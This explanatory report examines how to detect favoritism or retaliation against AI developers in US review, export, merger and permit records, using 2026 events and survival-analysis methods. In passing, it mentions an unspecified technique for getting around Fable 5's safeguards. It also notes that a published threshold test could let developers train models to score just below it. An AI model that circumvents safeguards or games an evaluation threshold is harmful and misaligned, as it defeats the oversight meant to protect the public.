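# Detecting selective regulatory treatment of AI developers from administrative timing and approval data

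## What selective treatment means and where AI developers face it

Selective regulatory treatment occurs when officials decide similar cases differently because of who the applicant is, and not for a reason the rules allow. It is favoritism when it benefits a firm, such as through a faster review or a lower standard, and retaliation when it harms a firm because of something the firm said, did or supported. Officials rarely put either motive in writing, so people who suspect one examine agency records of when each firm filed, when officials answered and what they decided. Researchers have used such records for years to study drug approvals, merger reviews and exemptions from taxes and tariffs. AI is a newer subject because governments have only recently begun to decide when some models may be released to the public.

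The question became pressing in the United States in June 2026. President Trump ordered a system of government review for the most capable models, citing "new national security considerations", and ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls that led the developer Anthropic to take its two newest models offline. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, grants that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But it warns that a president could hold back one company's model while a competitor releases its own, perhaps one in which the president's family has invested.

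Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is an example of alleged retaliation. As Kahn recounted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026), the company refused contract terms that would have let the military use its models for any lawful purpose, and the Pentagon then declared it a "supply chain risk". The civil liberties group EFF calls those sanctions clear retaliation for a public refusal, and a court suspended them with a preliminary injunction. The order of events is consistent with retaliation, but it cannot by itself show how the Pentagon would have treated another supplier that refused the same terms.

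### Three look-alikes

Some rules burden one firm more than others even when officials apply them fairly. Ramkumar reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (2026) that the review framework covers only closed, proprietary American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. It exempts open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves. Ramkumar's sources expected the burden to fall on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while SpaceX and Meta might escape it. An official who applies this rule faithfully treats nobody selectively, despite the large disparity between firms. If someone drafted the rule with a target in mind, the bias lies in the drafting, and comparing cases decided under the rule will not reveal it.

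A slow agency is easier to rule out as the explanation, given the right records. An understaffed office delays everyone, but a firm that has just quarreled with the government will tend to see its own wait as punishment. Axios reported in *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) that in June 2026 senior White House AI advisers were leaving and the Treasury Secretary was at odds with the National Cyber Director over the response to AI. Any developer with business before those offices that month might have waited longer for reasons unrelated to its identity.

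Selective treatment is hard to identify when a difference in risk could justify treating developers differently. According to Kahn, officials told Anthropic that they had acted after learning of a way around the safeguards on its model Fable 5. Anthropic replied that the same technique would probably unlock similar abilities in other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on which the government had placed no such controls. If Anthropic was right, officials treated similar cases differently, but they had a legitimate reason to do so if the abilities behind Fable 5's safeguards were much more dangerous. Asianet Newsable quoted David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, as giving another reason for the action, that Anthropic had refused safety requests, and as saying that it was unrelated to the company's court case.

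All of this assumes that an outsider can find out which reasons the rules allow, which is difficult for AI models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said in June that nobody, including the administration, seemed to know what a company must do to get a powerful model cleared. The White House said it finished its framework on August 1 but did not publish it, and a nonprofit sued for the text a month later, according to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Until the text is released, an auditor has to infer the permitted reasons from officials' stated purposes and their actions in earlier cases, which is a weaker basis than a published standard.

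### The decisions that leave dates and results

Four kinds of decision matter most to AI developers and leave records that someone could analyze.

The newest area is release review, meaning government examination of an AI model before its public release, whether or not the law requires it. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), governs this review. The Director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, determines whether a model is a "covered frontier model", using a classified test of its hacking abilities. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners". The order disclaims any mandatory license, but industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky. The export-control letter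 to Anthropic, signed by the Commerce Secretary, came from outside this process.

The order gives officials very wide discretion. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order does not define a trusted partner, limit how long partners' early access may last, or set a date for anyone else's access. The 30 days therefore do not run until public release, although press accounts often suggested that they did. A single model can have separate dates for government, partner and public access, and a study that confuses them will measure the wrong interval.

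Developers plainly care how long the government takes. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a summary by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a May draft allowed the government 90 days and that some in the industry had pushed for 14. The stakes are higher for a model already on sale. During the ban, the forecasting company FutureSearch put the low end of its estimate of Anthropic's value 90 days ahead at about $627 billion. Once the ban ended, it put the low end at about $720 billion, while its middle estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. These are one forecaster's judgments, and they suggest that investors had more to fear from a bad outcome than from the lost weeks of sales.

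Chip export licenses have a longer history. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides them, and the Departments of State, Defense and Energy can review applications. The applicant is usually the chip's seller, but delays also affect developers planning data centers abroad. A 1995 executive order gives the government 90 days to resolve an application or escalate it, not counting time spent waiting for certain answers and checks. The criteria, national security and foreign policy, leave officials a great deal of discretion, and courts seldom review their decisions. If a license is late, the buyer may turn to another supplier, and the chips lose value as newer ones appear.

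Two features of chip licensing complicate any comparison between applications. The government promises faster license reviews to companies it selects for its AI export program, as Axios noted, so a quick license may simply reflect membership in that program. The rules also change. Commerce issued an interim rule in November 2026 to close a loophole in chip exports (Dille, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, 2026), so an application from October may be a poor match for one from December.

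The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division review mergers and divide the cases between them. The merging companies notify both agencies and then wait, normally for 30 days. The reviewing agency can let the waiting period run out, end it early or issue a "second request", a demand for documents that usually adds months. The agency generally has to persuade a judge to block a deal permanently, so it has much more freedom to delay a deal than to block one. Delay alone can defeat a deal, because merger contracts carry deadlines, financing offers expire, and the engineers an AI company hoped to acquire may leave.

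Several bodies decide on permits for data centers and their power supply. A county or city rules on land use, a state environmental agency regulates emissions from gas turbines and backup generators, and the utility or regional grid operator controls the connection to the grid. Federal agencies are also involved if a project affects federal land or protected waters. These bodies have different amounts of discretion. A zoning board can reject a project on loosely worded grounds, while an engineer checking an air permit works mostly from numerical limits. During each month of delay, the developer pays for land and equipment that produce no computing power. These cases far outnumber model releases, but each site is different.

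### Had another firm filed it

For each of these decisions, the central question is how the agency would have handled the case if another firm had filed it.

The question is a counterfactual one, about something that did not happen, and social scientists frame studies of discrimination the same way. The National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) describes researchers as trying to determine whether a person's outcome would have been different had the person been of a different race. In that book, the effect of discrimination is the difference between the two outcomes. Nobody can observe both, so an auditor who knows that firm A waited 50 days cannot look up how long firm B would have waited with the same application.

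Not everyone accepts this framing. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that the counterfactual model of racial discrimination is wrong because it treats race as something one could switch while leaving an otherwise identical person in place. Companies are an easier case. One firm can buy a model from another without changing the model, so it makes sense to imagine the same model submitted under a different firm's name. Part of the objection still applies, because some relevant factors would change with the firm, such as the security of its servers and its record of fixing flaws.

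A developer's public statements can also affect how officials treat it. Anthropic had said that its Mythos model, on which Fable 5 rests, was too dangerous to release broadly, and Kahn quoted a researcher who thought the company had only itself to blame when the government believed it. Officials had a legitimate reason to act if they used that warning as evidence about the model, but they were retaliating if they acted because they resented the company for such statements. An auditor therefore has to decide how to treat a statement like this before making any comparisons.

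Since the second outcome is always missing, the practical substitute is a comparator, a case similar enough in every legitimate respect that the agency should have handled it the same way. Anthropic offered GPT-5.5 as a comparator. A small invented example can show the statistical ideas needed to judge how well such comparisons work.

Suppose an agency has reviewed four models from firm A and four from firm B. Three of A's reviews took more than 30 days, compared with one of B's, and firm A complains.

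The agency might first point to a confounder, a difference between cases that affects both which firm is involved and how the case is decided. Perhaps three of A's models and one of B's have strong hacking abilities, and officials spend longer on such models regardless of who files them. That would account for the whole gap. Kaye and Stern's *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods* (2025), the statistics chapter in the manual that American judges use, gives a medical example. Some investigators once concluded that herpes causes cervical cancer, because women with herpes get it more often. The main cause turned out to be a different virus, which women with herpes were also more likely to have been exposed to.

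Even if the eight models are alike, the gap might be luck. There are 70 ways to distribute four slow reviews among eight models, and in 17 of them firm A receives three or more. Chance alone would produce a gap this large against A about 24 percent of the time. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance would produce one at least as extreme less than 5 percent of the time, a threshold that Kaye and Stern describe as only a common convention. Firm A's result falls well short of it. The 24 percent is calculated by assuming that the slow reviews were distributed by chance, so it is not the probability that the agency is innocent.

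Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect an effect that exists. If the agency is biased, so that each of A's models has a 75 percent chance of a slow review and each of B's has a 25 percent chance, a test based on four models from each developer would usually miss the bias. The result would be significant evidence of bias against A at the 5 percent level only if all of A's reviews were slow and none of B's were, which would happen about one time in ten. With 40 models from each, the test would almost always detect the same bias. Kaye and Stern advise calling a nonsignificant result from a low-power study "inconclusive rather than negative". This advice matters here because the most advanced AI developers are few and each releases only a handful of major models a year.

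### Five places where bias can enter

Bias can affect a case's routing, its speed, the approval decision, the conditions attached to approval, and later enforcement. Timing data measure speed well and the other four poorly or not at all.

Selective treatment is easiest to detect in review speed. If comparable applications from two firms take 20 days and 60 days, the difference is visible from the dates, provided that the records show when each review clock started and stopped.

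Routing is the choice of which cases go to ordinary review and which to extra scrutiny. For AI models, the main routing decision is whether a model counts as covered, and Ramkumar's sources warned that developers and the White House could read the definition differently. Dates can reveal bias in routing only if the data include the models that did not get extra scrutiny. Suppose officials send all of developer A's models to the 30-day review but only one of developer B's equally capable models, and every review takes 30 days. An auditor who looks only at reviewed models will find that both developers waited equally long.

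Approval decisions have an outcome as well as a date, and the outcome deserves its own analysis. The two can't always be separated, though, because officials who would prefer not to refuse a firm openly can leave its application pending until the firm gives up. Such a case appears in the records as a long review or a voluntary withdrawal, so analysts who exclude unfinished and withdrawn cases may be excluding the refusals they want to find.

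Timing data show almost nothing about the conditions attached to an approval and can even mislead about them. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (July 2026) cited two people who said that the administration had begun to dictate which companies could have the newest models. A White House official told the network that the White House does not approve private companies' releases. If the two sources were right, a developer could win clearance within a week and still have to keep its model from most of its customers. That developer would look favored if clearance time were the only measure. A firm may also get faster clearance by accepting terms that a competitor rejects, in which case the faster firm is the one under the more burdensome terms.

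Review times don't measure enforcement, which comes after review ends. Anthropic's Fable 5 was already on the market when the export-control letter arrived. Officials can also be lenient at this stage. In its AI Action Plan, the administration told the FTC to re-examine investigations from the previous administration in case they placed unwarranted constraints on AI development, according to a summary by the law firm Paul Hastings. A study of enforcement needs to measure the time from the day officials learn of a problem to the day they act. It also needs to include complaints they never acted on, which are the least likely to appear in any public record.

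## Getting the records and building a table of cases

Every test for selective treatment starts from a table of cases, with one row for each application, including those that were rejected or never reached a decision. Compiling the table is mostly clerical work, but careless choices can create a false difference in how two firms were treated or hide a real one.

### One row per application

For each case, the table needs to show the applicant, the product, the filing date, and the date the agency accepted the filing as complete. It also needs to show every pause and information request, how the agency routed the application, the decision and its date, any conditions, and any withdrawal. The rows below are invented. They show cases at an agency that reviews AI models, as an auditor might have recorded them on June 30.

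| Applicant | Product | Filed | Accepted as complete | Pauses and information requests | Routing | Decision | Conditions | Decision date | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | A-1 | Mar 2 | Mar 4 | None | Ordinary | Cleared | None | Mar 24 | No |
| Birch | B-1 | Mar 3 | Mar 20 | Apr 1 to Apr 15, test logs | Extra scrutiny | Cleared | Selected customers only for 60 days | May 8 | No |
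| Alder | A-2 | Apr 10 | Apr 13 | None | Screened out | No review needed | None | Apr 15 | No |
| Birch | B-2 | Apr 20 | Apr 28 | From May 6, security plan | Extra scrutiny | None | None | None | Jun 12 |
| Cedar | C-1 | May 18 | Jun 1 | None | Ordinary | Pending | None | None | No |

From the filing date, Birch waited 66 days for B-1 and Alder waited 22 days for A-1. But Birch's application was incomplete for the first 17 days, and the agency later stopped its review clock for two weeks while it waited for test logs. If the auditor counts only the days when the agency had a complete file and no outstanding questions, Birch waited 35 days and Alder waited 20, which reduces the gap from 44 days to 15.

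The smaller figure may mislead, because an official who wants to slow a firm down can call its application incomplete or keep asking it questions, and subtracting the resulting days would erase the evidence. It would be safer for an auditor to calculate both figures and record what officials asked for and how quickly the firm answered. If officials demanded test logs from Birch and never from Alder, the pause is a difference in treatment that needs explaining.

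A hurried auditor would drop the last three rows. A-2 never went through a full review, but without it the table would not show that the agency sent both of Birch's models to extra scrutiny and neither of Alder's. B-2 and C-1 have no decision date, but omitting unfinished cases biases estimates of review time.

Two more columns are worth adding, one for the source of each date and one for the version of the rules in force, which can change. For example, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told AI companies in August 2026 that they might end the exemption of open-weight models from release review. An auditor should also decide how to handle unclear cases, such as whether a resubmission counts as a new case, before comparing firms. Otherwise the auditor can too easily decide each one in a way that favors the expected answer.

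### What agencies publish

How much of this table an outsider can fill in depends on the kind of decision.

| Decision | Approvals | Refusals | Pending cases | Filing dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merger review | Early terminations | Lawsuits to block a deal | No | No |
| Drug approval | Yes | Many, since 2025 | Generally no | Yes, for approved drugs |
| Tariff exemptions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
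| Export licenses | Totals only | Totals only | No | No |
| AI release review | No regular record | No regular record | No | No |

Tariff exemptions have the best records. When the United States put tariffs on Chinese imports and foreign steel during the first Trump administration, it let companies apply for exemptions and posted their requests online, along with competitors' objections and the decisions. Companies could black out confidential business details, but a researcher could see who had applied, who had been refused and who was still waiting.

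The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) posts its drug approval letters, which normally give the date it received the application. It usually keeps even the existence of a pending application confidential unless the company has disclosed it. For decades it treated refusals the same way, but in July 2025 it began releasing its refusal letters in batches.

Merger records are less complete. Federal law keeps the companies' filings confidential. If the agencies end a waiting period early, as they do in easy cases, they publish a notice with the companies' names and the date the period ended, but not the filing date. If the waiting period expires on its own, they publish no notice. Outsiders usually learn of a second request from the companies.

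The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the government to withhold export license applications and the decisions on them unless the Secretary of Commerce finds that release is in the national interest. The Bureau of Industry and Security publishes totals, which can show that licensing has slowed but not which applicants were affected. Congressional committees can obtain individual records, and the House has released some that concern chips. Anyone planning a records request can consult the Department of Justice's list of secrecy statutes that courts have accepted as grounds for withholding. The list marks the statutes on which courts have disagreed.

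Release review has no public docket. The White House planned to give details of its framework only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) recounts that the White House previewed the rules to a selected group and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. This affects the table because a firm that has read the rules can prepare a better filing and may get a quicker answer without any favoritism in the review itself. Published test results may also be getting scarcer. In June, Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to the administration about reports that it had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's model-testing office, to stop publishing its findings.

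### The lawsuit over the release framework

*Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director* is the main attempt so far to obtain these rules through a lawsuit. It began with a request under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which entitles anyone to federal agency records unless one of nine exemptions applies.

On August 7, 2026, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sent its *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) to four agencies: the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security. The request covered six categories of records. Three concerned the release-review framework: its full text, the companies that had joined or been considered, and its legal authority. The other three covered the terms, participants and legal authority of GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse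 for software vulnerabilities that the White House had announced in July.

The group asked the agencies to process its request ahead of others, and the law gives them ten days to rule on that. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) describes how each agency responded. ONCD replied on August 17 that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The Office of Science and Technology Policy said that the request had to be sent another way, so the group resent it on August 25. The Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security did not respond within the ten days.

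ONCD's excuse is plausible. In the third quarter of fiscal 2026, it received only 13 requests and processed 110, but it had a backlog of 144 (Office of the National Cyber Director, 2026). Delay was also common across the government. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that requesters filed a record 1.7 million FOIA requests in fiscal 2025 and that the backlog reached an all-time high. The August delay alone therefore doesn't show that officials singled out this request.

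Protect Democracy sued on September 1 and sought a preliminary injunction. Its proposed order (Protect Democracy, 2026) would have required the agencies to finish searching by September 15, hand over the records by September 30, and supply a Vaughn index, which describes each withheld record and gives the legal reason for withholding it. The group wanted the records quickly because legal protections that GOLD EAGLE relied on were due to expire on September 30, and new models were being reviewed under rules that outsiders could not examine.

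Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argued that the framework did not appear to be classified. The president's order called for a classified benchmark but did not call for the framework to be classified, and officials had already shown the framework to private companies. An unnamed White House official had told reporters that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

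The two sides then reached an agreement, and in a joint status report on September 15, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories: the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to AI companies, documents identifying the "trusted partners", and the legal authority for both programs. It no longer asked for a list of the developers taking part. In early November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had still declined to produce the key documents.

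ONCD sent the refusal on October 30 in a letter covering all four agencies. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the letter and the index that came with it. The government had found 30 records totaling 60 pages, withheld every page, and said it could not reasonably separate out any part for release.

One record is the framework, a seven-page document dated July 31. The government withheld it under Exemption 1, for classified national security information; Exemption 3, for information that another statute protects, here the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015; and Exemption 5, for privileged material such as presidential communications and internal deliberations. Another record is a seven-page May 24 draft of the executive order, withheld under Exemption 5 alone. The government cited this draft as its record of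 the legal authority for both programs. The other 28 records, totaling 46 pages, are messages to AI labs naming trusted partners cleared for early access to a model. The government claimed Exemptions 1 and 3 for these messages. It also claimed Exemption 4, for confidential commercial information, because it had drawn the partners from the labs' customer lists. The index lists no record described as GOLD EAGLE's terms.

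The claim of classification is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, because Exemption 1 applies only to properly classified information. But an anonymous comment to reporters isn't conclusive, and judges usually defer considerably to agencies on national security. As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions in the documents it reviewed.

The refusal letter included some timing data. The 28 messages run from June 25 to September 17, so officials were clearing partners before the framework was finished and continued for weeks afterward. But an auditor can't use the messages to compare developers, because the letter doesn't identify the participating companies or the models under review, and one model could account for many messages.

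A complete win in this case would produce the rules and the names of trusted partners but no table of cases, because neither version of the request asked when each developer submitted a model or when officials finished with it. A request for those dates would ask for any existing log or spreadsheet that tracks submissions, since FOIA does not require an agency to create a new record. If officials objected to naming the developers, the requester could propose replacing each name with a code. Coded data could still show whether one developer waited much longer than the rest, but identifying that developer would require other evidence.

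### Rebuilding dates from public sources

Until agencies release such logs, an auditor has to piece the dates together from what companies, journalists and litigants have made public. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is a good example of how much can be reconstructed this way.

OpenAI said at launch that it had previewed the models' capabilities to the government and, at the government's request, was starting with a small group of trusted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had been planning an open launch. CNBC reported the limited launch on June 26. Axios reported on July 8, as quoted by the Center for American Progress, that the administration had approved a broad release. The auditor can enter June 26 for partner access and "by July 8" for clearance, a gap of at most about 12 days. The filing date stays blank because OpenAI's statement establishes only that the government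 saw something before the launch, so nobody can calculate the length of the whole review.

Dates in press reports are often slightly wrong or belong to a different event. Mitchell dated the executive order June 3, but the president signed it on June 2. The government's index dates the framework July 31, but reporters learned that it wasn't finished until August 3. Protect Democracy's complaint says that the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models on June 30, while other accounts say the episode ended on July 1. A day's difference hardly matters in a six-month merger review, but it matters more for those controls, which lasted only 18 days. The simplest remedy is to record the earliest and latest possible dates for each event and check whether the conclusion holds for both.

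Securities filings are more dependable, because a company that misleads its investors can face lawsuits and penalties. In April 2025, for instance, the chipmaker Nvidia disclosed in a filing that the government had told it on April 9 that it would need a license to sell its H20 chip to China. But companies report only what is important to investors, so a routine license that arrives on time rarely appears. Privately held developers don't file such reports. Two leading AI companies were reportedly preparing to go public when Protect Democracy sued, and their filings would make this source more useful.

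Court records can contain exact times and copies of letters that nobody else has published, but a complaint is one side's account. Lawyers write "on information and belief" when their client lacks direct knowledge. Protect Democracy's complaint uses that phrase for its claim that OpenAI negotiated a private agreement with the government in late June. The auditor should mark an entry based on such a claim as weaker than one based on a letter attached to the complaint.

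Selective publicity is a worse problem than any of these errors, because checking dates cannot fix it. Suppose two developers each have ten reviews, eight lasting 20 days and two lasting 70, so both wait 30 days on average. If the first complains publicly about its two slow reviews and never mentions the others, while the second announces all ten, a table built from news stories will show an average of 70 days for the first and 30 for the second, even if every date in it is correct.

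The opposite bias is also possible. A firm that fears further punishment, or hopes for a favor, may keep quiet about a long delay, so the worst-treated firm may appear to have had no trouble. An auditor can limit both biases by starting with a list of every major model launch, rather than with the disputes, and looking for evidence that each one was reviewed. Launches where the search finds nothing stay in the table, with blanks. This method still misses any model that a developer abandoned before announcing it.

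### Secrecy and the bills in Congress

There are good reasons to withhold some of this information. A filing date could reveal a coming launch to competitors, and a list of trusted partners could expose a developer's customers. Publishing the exact test for a covered model might help a developer train one to score just below the threshold. Foreign spies might infer from a long review which laboratory has a model worth stealing. A coalition that urged the White House to publish the framework conceded that the White House might legitimately withhold some portions (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). Protect Democracy did not ask for the classified benchmarks.

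These reasons support redactions and delay much better than withholding everything. Once a model is on sale, its submission date reveals little to a competitor. An agency could publish dates and results some months after each decision, report pending cases only as a total, and give the full table to a congressional committee. It is also unclear how much of the present secrecy is about security. Fortune (2026) noted in August that the administration might instead have wanted to avoid outside input.

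Congress has mainly considered disclosure by developers. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan presented as an alternative to federal oversight that was "ad hoc, opaque and blunt", according to *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House* (Whitford, 2026). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a public registry of frontier developers and audit reports that companies could redact to protect trade secrets and security. Developers would also have to disclose their owners, at least to the Commerce Department, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill. If auditors could see the ownership data, it would help them investigate whether officials favored firms in which they or their relatives had invested.

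The July bill would also have kept some records from the public. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* explains that an under secretary at Commerce would have received unredacted versions of developers' reports. PolicyRisk, which tracks legislation, says the bill would have exempted outside assessors' reports and their supporting materials from FOIA. An outsider could then have known which companies Commerce oversaw but would have been unable to check how it had judged their models.

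Trahan has since revised the bill, and two rival bills have appeared. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. All would create a regulator within the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, while the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies. The comparison mentions no duty to publish the dates or results of individual reviews. A formal approval requirement would at least produce an official application and answer for each case, which the present voluntary system may not. To make these records usable, Congress would have to require the regulator to publish, after a fixed delay, when each application arrived, when the review clock stopped and how the case ended, including refusals and withdrawals.

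## Measuring review time when some cases are unfinished

Even with a complete table of cases, an auditor can calculate different waiting times for the same firm, depending on which days they count and how they treat cases that have no decision yet.

### Which days count

Review time can include or exclude the days an agency spends waiting for the applicant, so a company and an agency can report very different figures and both be right. The FDA publishes both measures for medical devices. Its *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026) covers the 510(k) process, in which a company tries to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Decisions on applications from fiscal 2025 took an average of 141 days. The agency had the file under review for 76 of those days and spent the rest waiting for the company.

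The FDA's agreement with the device industry sets the rules for these clocks. "FDA days" begin when the agency receives a version of the application that it can accept for review. A formal letter asking for additional information stops the clock, but informal questions do not. If one reviewer asks for a test result by letter and another asks for the same result informally, their applications will show different numbers of FDA days. The 141-day total also starts only with an accepted application. In fiscal 2025 the agency turned back 281 applications at the first attempt and later accepted 243 of them. Neither FDA days nor the 141-day total includes the time those companies lost before acceptance.

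The FDA tries to decide 95 percent of these cases within 90 FDA days, and many decisions come just inside that limit. The 40th percentile was 85 FDA days and the 80th was 90. The number of days companies took varied far more, from zero at the 20th percentile to 150 at the 80th. An auditor who compared only FDA days might therefore find almost no difference between two firms, even if officials had sent one of them many more demands for information. Some of the variation in company time, however, must come from slow replies.

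Some rules extend a deadline instead of stopping the clock. If a company makes a major addition to a drug application, such as a new safety study, the FDA may extend its target date by three months, once per review cycle. AI release review could raise a similar problem if a developer retrained its model halfway through, because someone would have to decide whether the review had started again.

Officials can influence when a review clock starts and stops, so calendar days from the first filing are the best starting point. The narrower clocks then help show how that time was spent.

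### Cases with no decision yet

Suppose firms A and B have each filed ten cases. Officials approved six of A's cases after 40 days each, and the other four are still pending at 120 days. Officials approved all ten of B's cases after 50 days each.

If the auditor averages only the decided cases, A waited 40 days and B waited 50, so A looks like the favored firm. Yet four of A's cases have already waited more than twice as long as any of B's. These cases are censored, meaning that only a lower limit on the time is known (Bradburn, Clark and colleagues, 2003, *Survival Analysis Part II*). Even if officials approved all four today, A's average would be 72 days. In *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004) found that leaving out unapproved drugs hid much of the large firms' advantage.

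A simple correction is to divide each firm's approvals by the total days its cases have waited, including pending cases. Firm A has six approvals in 720 days (6 × 40 plus 4 × 120), or one per 120 days of waiting. Firm B has ten in 500 days, or one per 50. These figures estimate the approval hazard, which is the rate at which officials approve cases that are still pending. Firm B's rate is higher, which reverses the ranking.

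This calculation assumes a constant hazard, but the hazard was not constant here. Officials approved none of A's cases before day 40, six on day 40, and none after that. If the auditor had collected the data when A's pending cases were 60 days old, A's rate would have been one approval per 80 days. The rate is useful for showing that the average of decided cases is misleading, but it depends too much on the cutoff date to be the main result.

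The FDA's device figures have the same problem. On June 30, 1,450 of the 2,454 accepted applications from fiscal 2026 were still pending. The average time to a decision was 87 days, apparently a large improvement on 141, but the fiscal year was only nine months old, so the average could not yet include the slowest cases. MedTech Dive (2026) reported an average of about 156 days for devices cleared in the first half of 2026, regardless of when companies had filed, which was seven or eight days longer than before. That approach includes older cases, but the average rises when an agency works through a backlog of old applications, even though the agency is getting more done.

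For its official average, the FDA waits until 99 percent of a year's cases have a decision and then drops the fastest and slowest 2 percent. Both steps are a problem for an auditor who suspects retaliation. The dispute may end before that many cases are decided, and the slowest 2 percent may include the cases the firm is complaining about.

### Comparing two curves

Medical researchers have the same difficulty when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They developed methods called survival analysis to deal with it, and *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) introduces the basic ones. In a study of regulators, approval takes the place of death, and "survival" means that a case is still waiting.

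The Kaplan-Meier curve estimates the share of cases still waiting a given number of days after filing. The auditor needs only the length of each wait and whether it ended in approval. For each day on which a case was approved, counted from filing, the auditor multiplies the previous share by 1 − d/n, where d is the number of cases approved that day and n is the number still under observation just before those approvals. The invented firm in this table filed five cases on different dates, so its two pending cases have waited for different lengths of time.

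| Day of review | Event | Cases under observation | Estimated share still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | One approved | 5 | 4/5 = 80% |
| 30 | Data end for one pending case | 4 | 80% |
| 40 | One approved | 3 | 80% × 2/3 = 53% |
| 60 | One approved | 2 | 53% × 1/2 = 27% |
| 90 | Data end for the other pending case | 1 | 27% |

The case that was pending at 30 days counts toward the first step because it was still waiting on day 20. It then drops out without counting as either fast or slow. The right-hand end of the curve is sensitive to individual cases, since a single approval on day 60 cut the estimate in half.

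*Pitfalls and perils of survival analysis under incorrect assumptions* explains that the method assumes cases that leave the count have the same prospects as those that stay. This is reasonable if a case leaves only because the auditor's data end, as long as officials haven't changed how they treat newer filings, but not if a firm withdraws the case because it expects to lose.

For the original two firms, A's curve drops to 40 percent on day 40 and stays there, while B's stays at 100 percent until day 50 and then drops to zero. Because the curves cross, any single summary can mislead. A's median wait is 40 days and B's is 50, so the median also makes A look favored.

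The usual way to compare two such curves is the log-rank test. For each day with approvals, the auditor calculates how many firm A would be expected to receive if the firm's identity made no difference. On day 40, ten of the 20 pending cases belonged to A, so its expected share of the six approvals was three. On day 50, A had four of the 14 remaining cases, so its expected share of the ten approvals was about 2.9. A's expected total was therefore about 5.9, and it received six. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 91 percent of the time. The test shows no sign of a difference, although four of A's cases remain unapproved and none of B's do.

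The test failed because A's surplus on day 40 canceled its deficit on day 50. It works best when one firm is slower throughout. When the curves cross, it makes more sense to compare the share of each firm's cases still pending on a fixed day. *Standardised survival probabilities* recommends this approach for medical studies as often more informative. On day 60, four cases were pending, all of them A's. If the firm made no difference, all four would belong to A about 4 percent of the time, and to the same firm, whichever it was, about 9 percent of the time. With so few cases, that is suggestive at best. The auditor also has to choose the day in advance, perhaps using the agency's own target, because a search through every possible day will usually turn up a large gap.

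### Adjusting for differences between cases

An auditor often needs to allow for several differences at once, such as a model's hacking ability and the number of cases ahead of it. The most common tool is the Cox model:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h(t) is the approval hazard on day t, and the x values describe the case. For example, x₁ might be 1 for firm A and 0 for firm B, and x₂ might be a risk score. The baseline hazard, h₀(t), is the hazard for a case whose x values are all zero. Fitting the model to the approved and pending cases together gives estimates of the β values. The main result is exp(β₁), the hazard ratio. A ratio of 0.5 would mean that, among pending cases with the same risk score, officials approve A's at half the rate of B's.

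The Cox model is convenient because the auditor doesn't have to specify the baseline hazard, which can rise, fall or jump before a deadline. But the model assumes proportional hazards, meaning that the hazard ratio between the firms stays the same throughout the review. The two-firm example violates this assumption badly, and the model would give a ratio just above 1, as if officials had treated A and B almost alike.

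According to *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice*, real data rarely satisfy this assumption. One reason is that the mix of pending cases changes over time. If officials approve B's easy cases promptly but delay A's, then after two months B will have mostly hard cases left, while A will still have many easy ones. Officials may then approve A's remaining cases as quickly as B's, so the hazard ratio is close to 1 even though A's cases still take longer than B's cases of equal difficulty.

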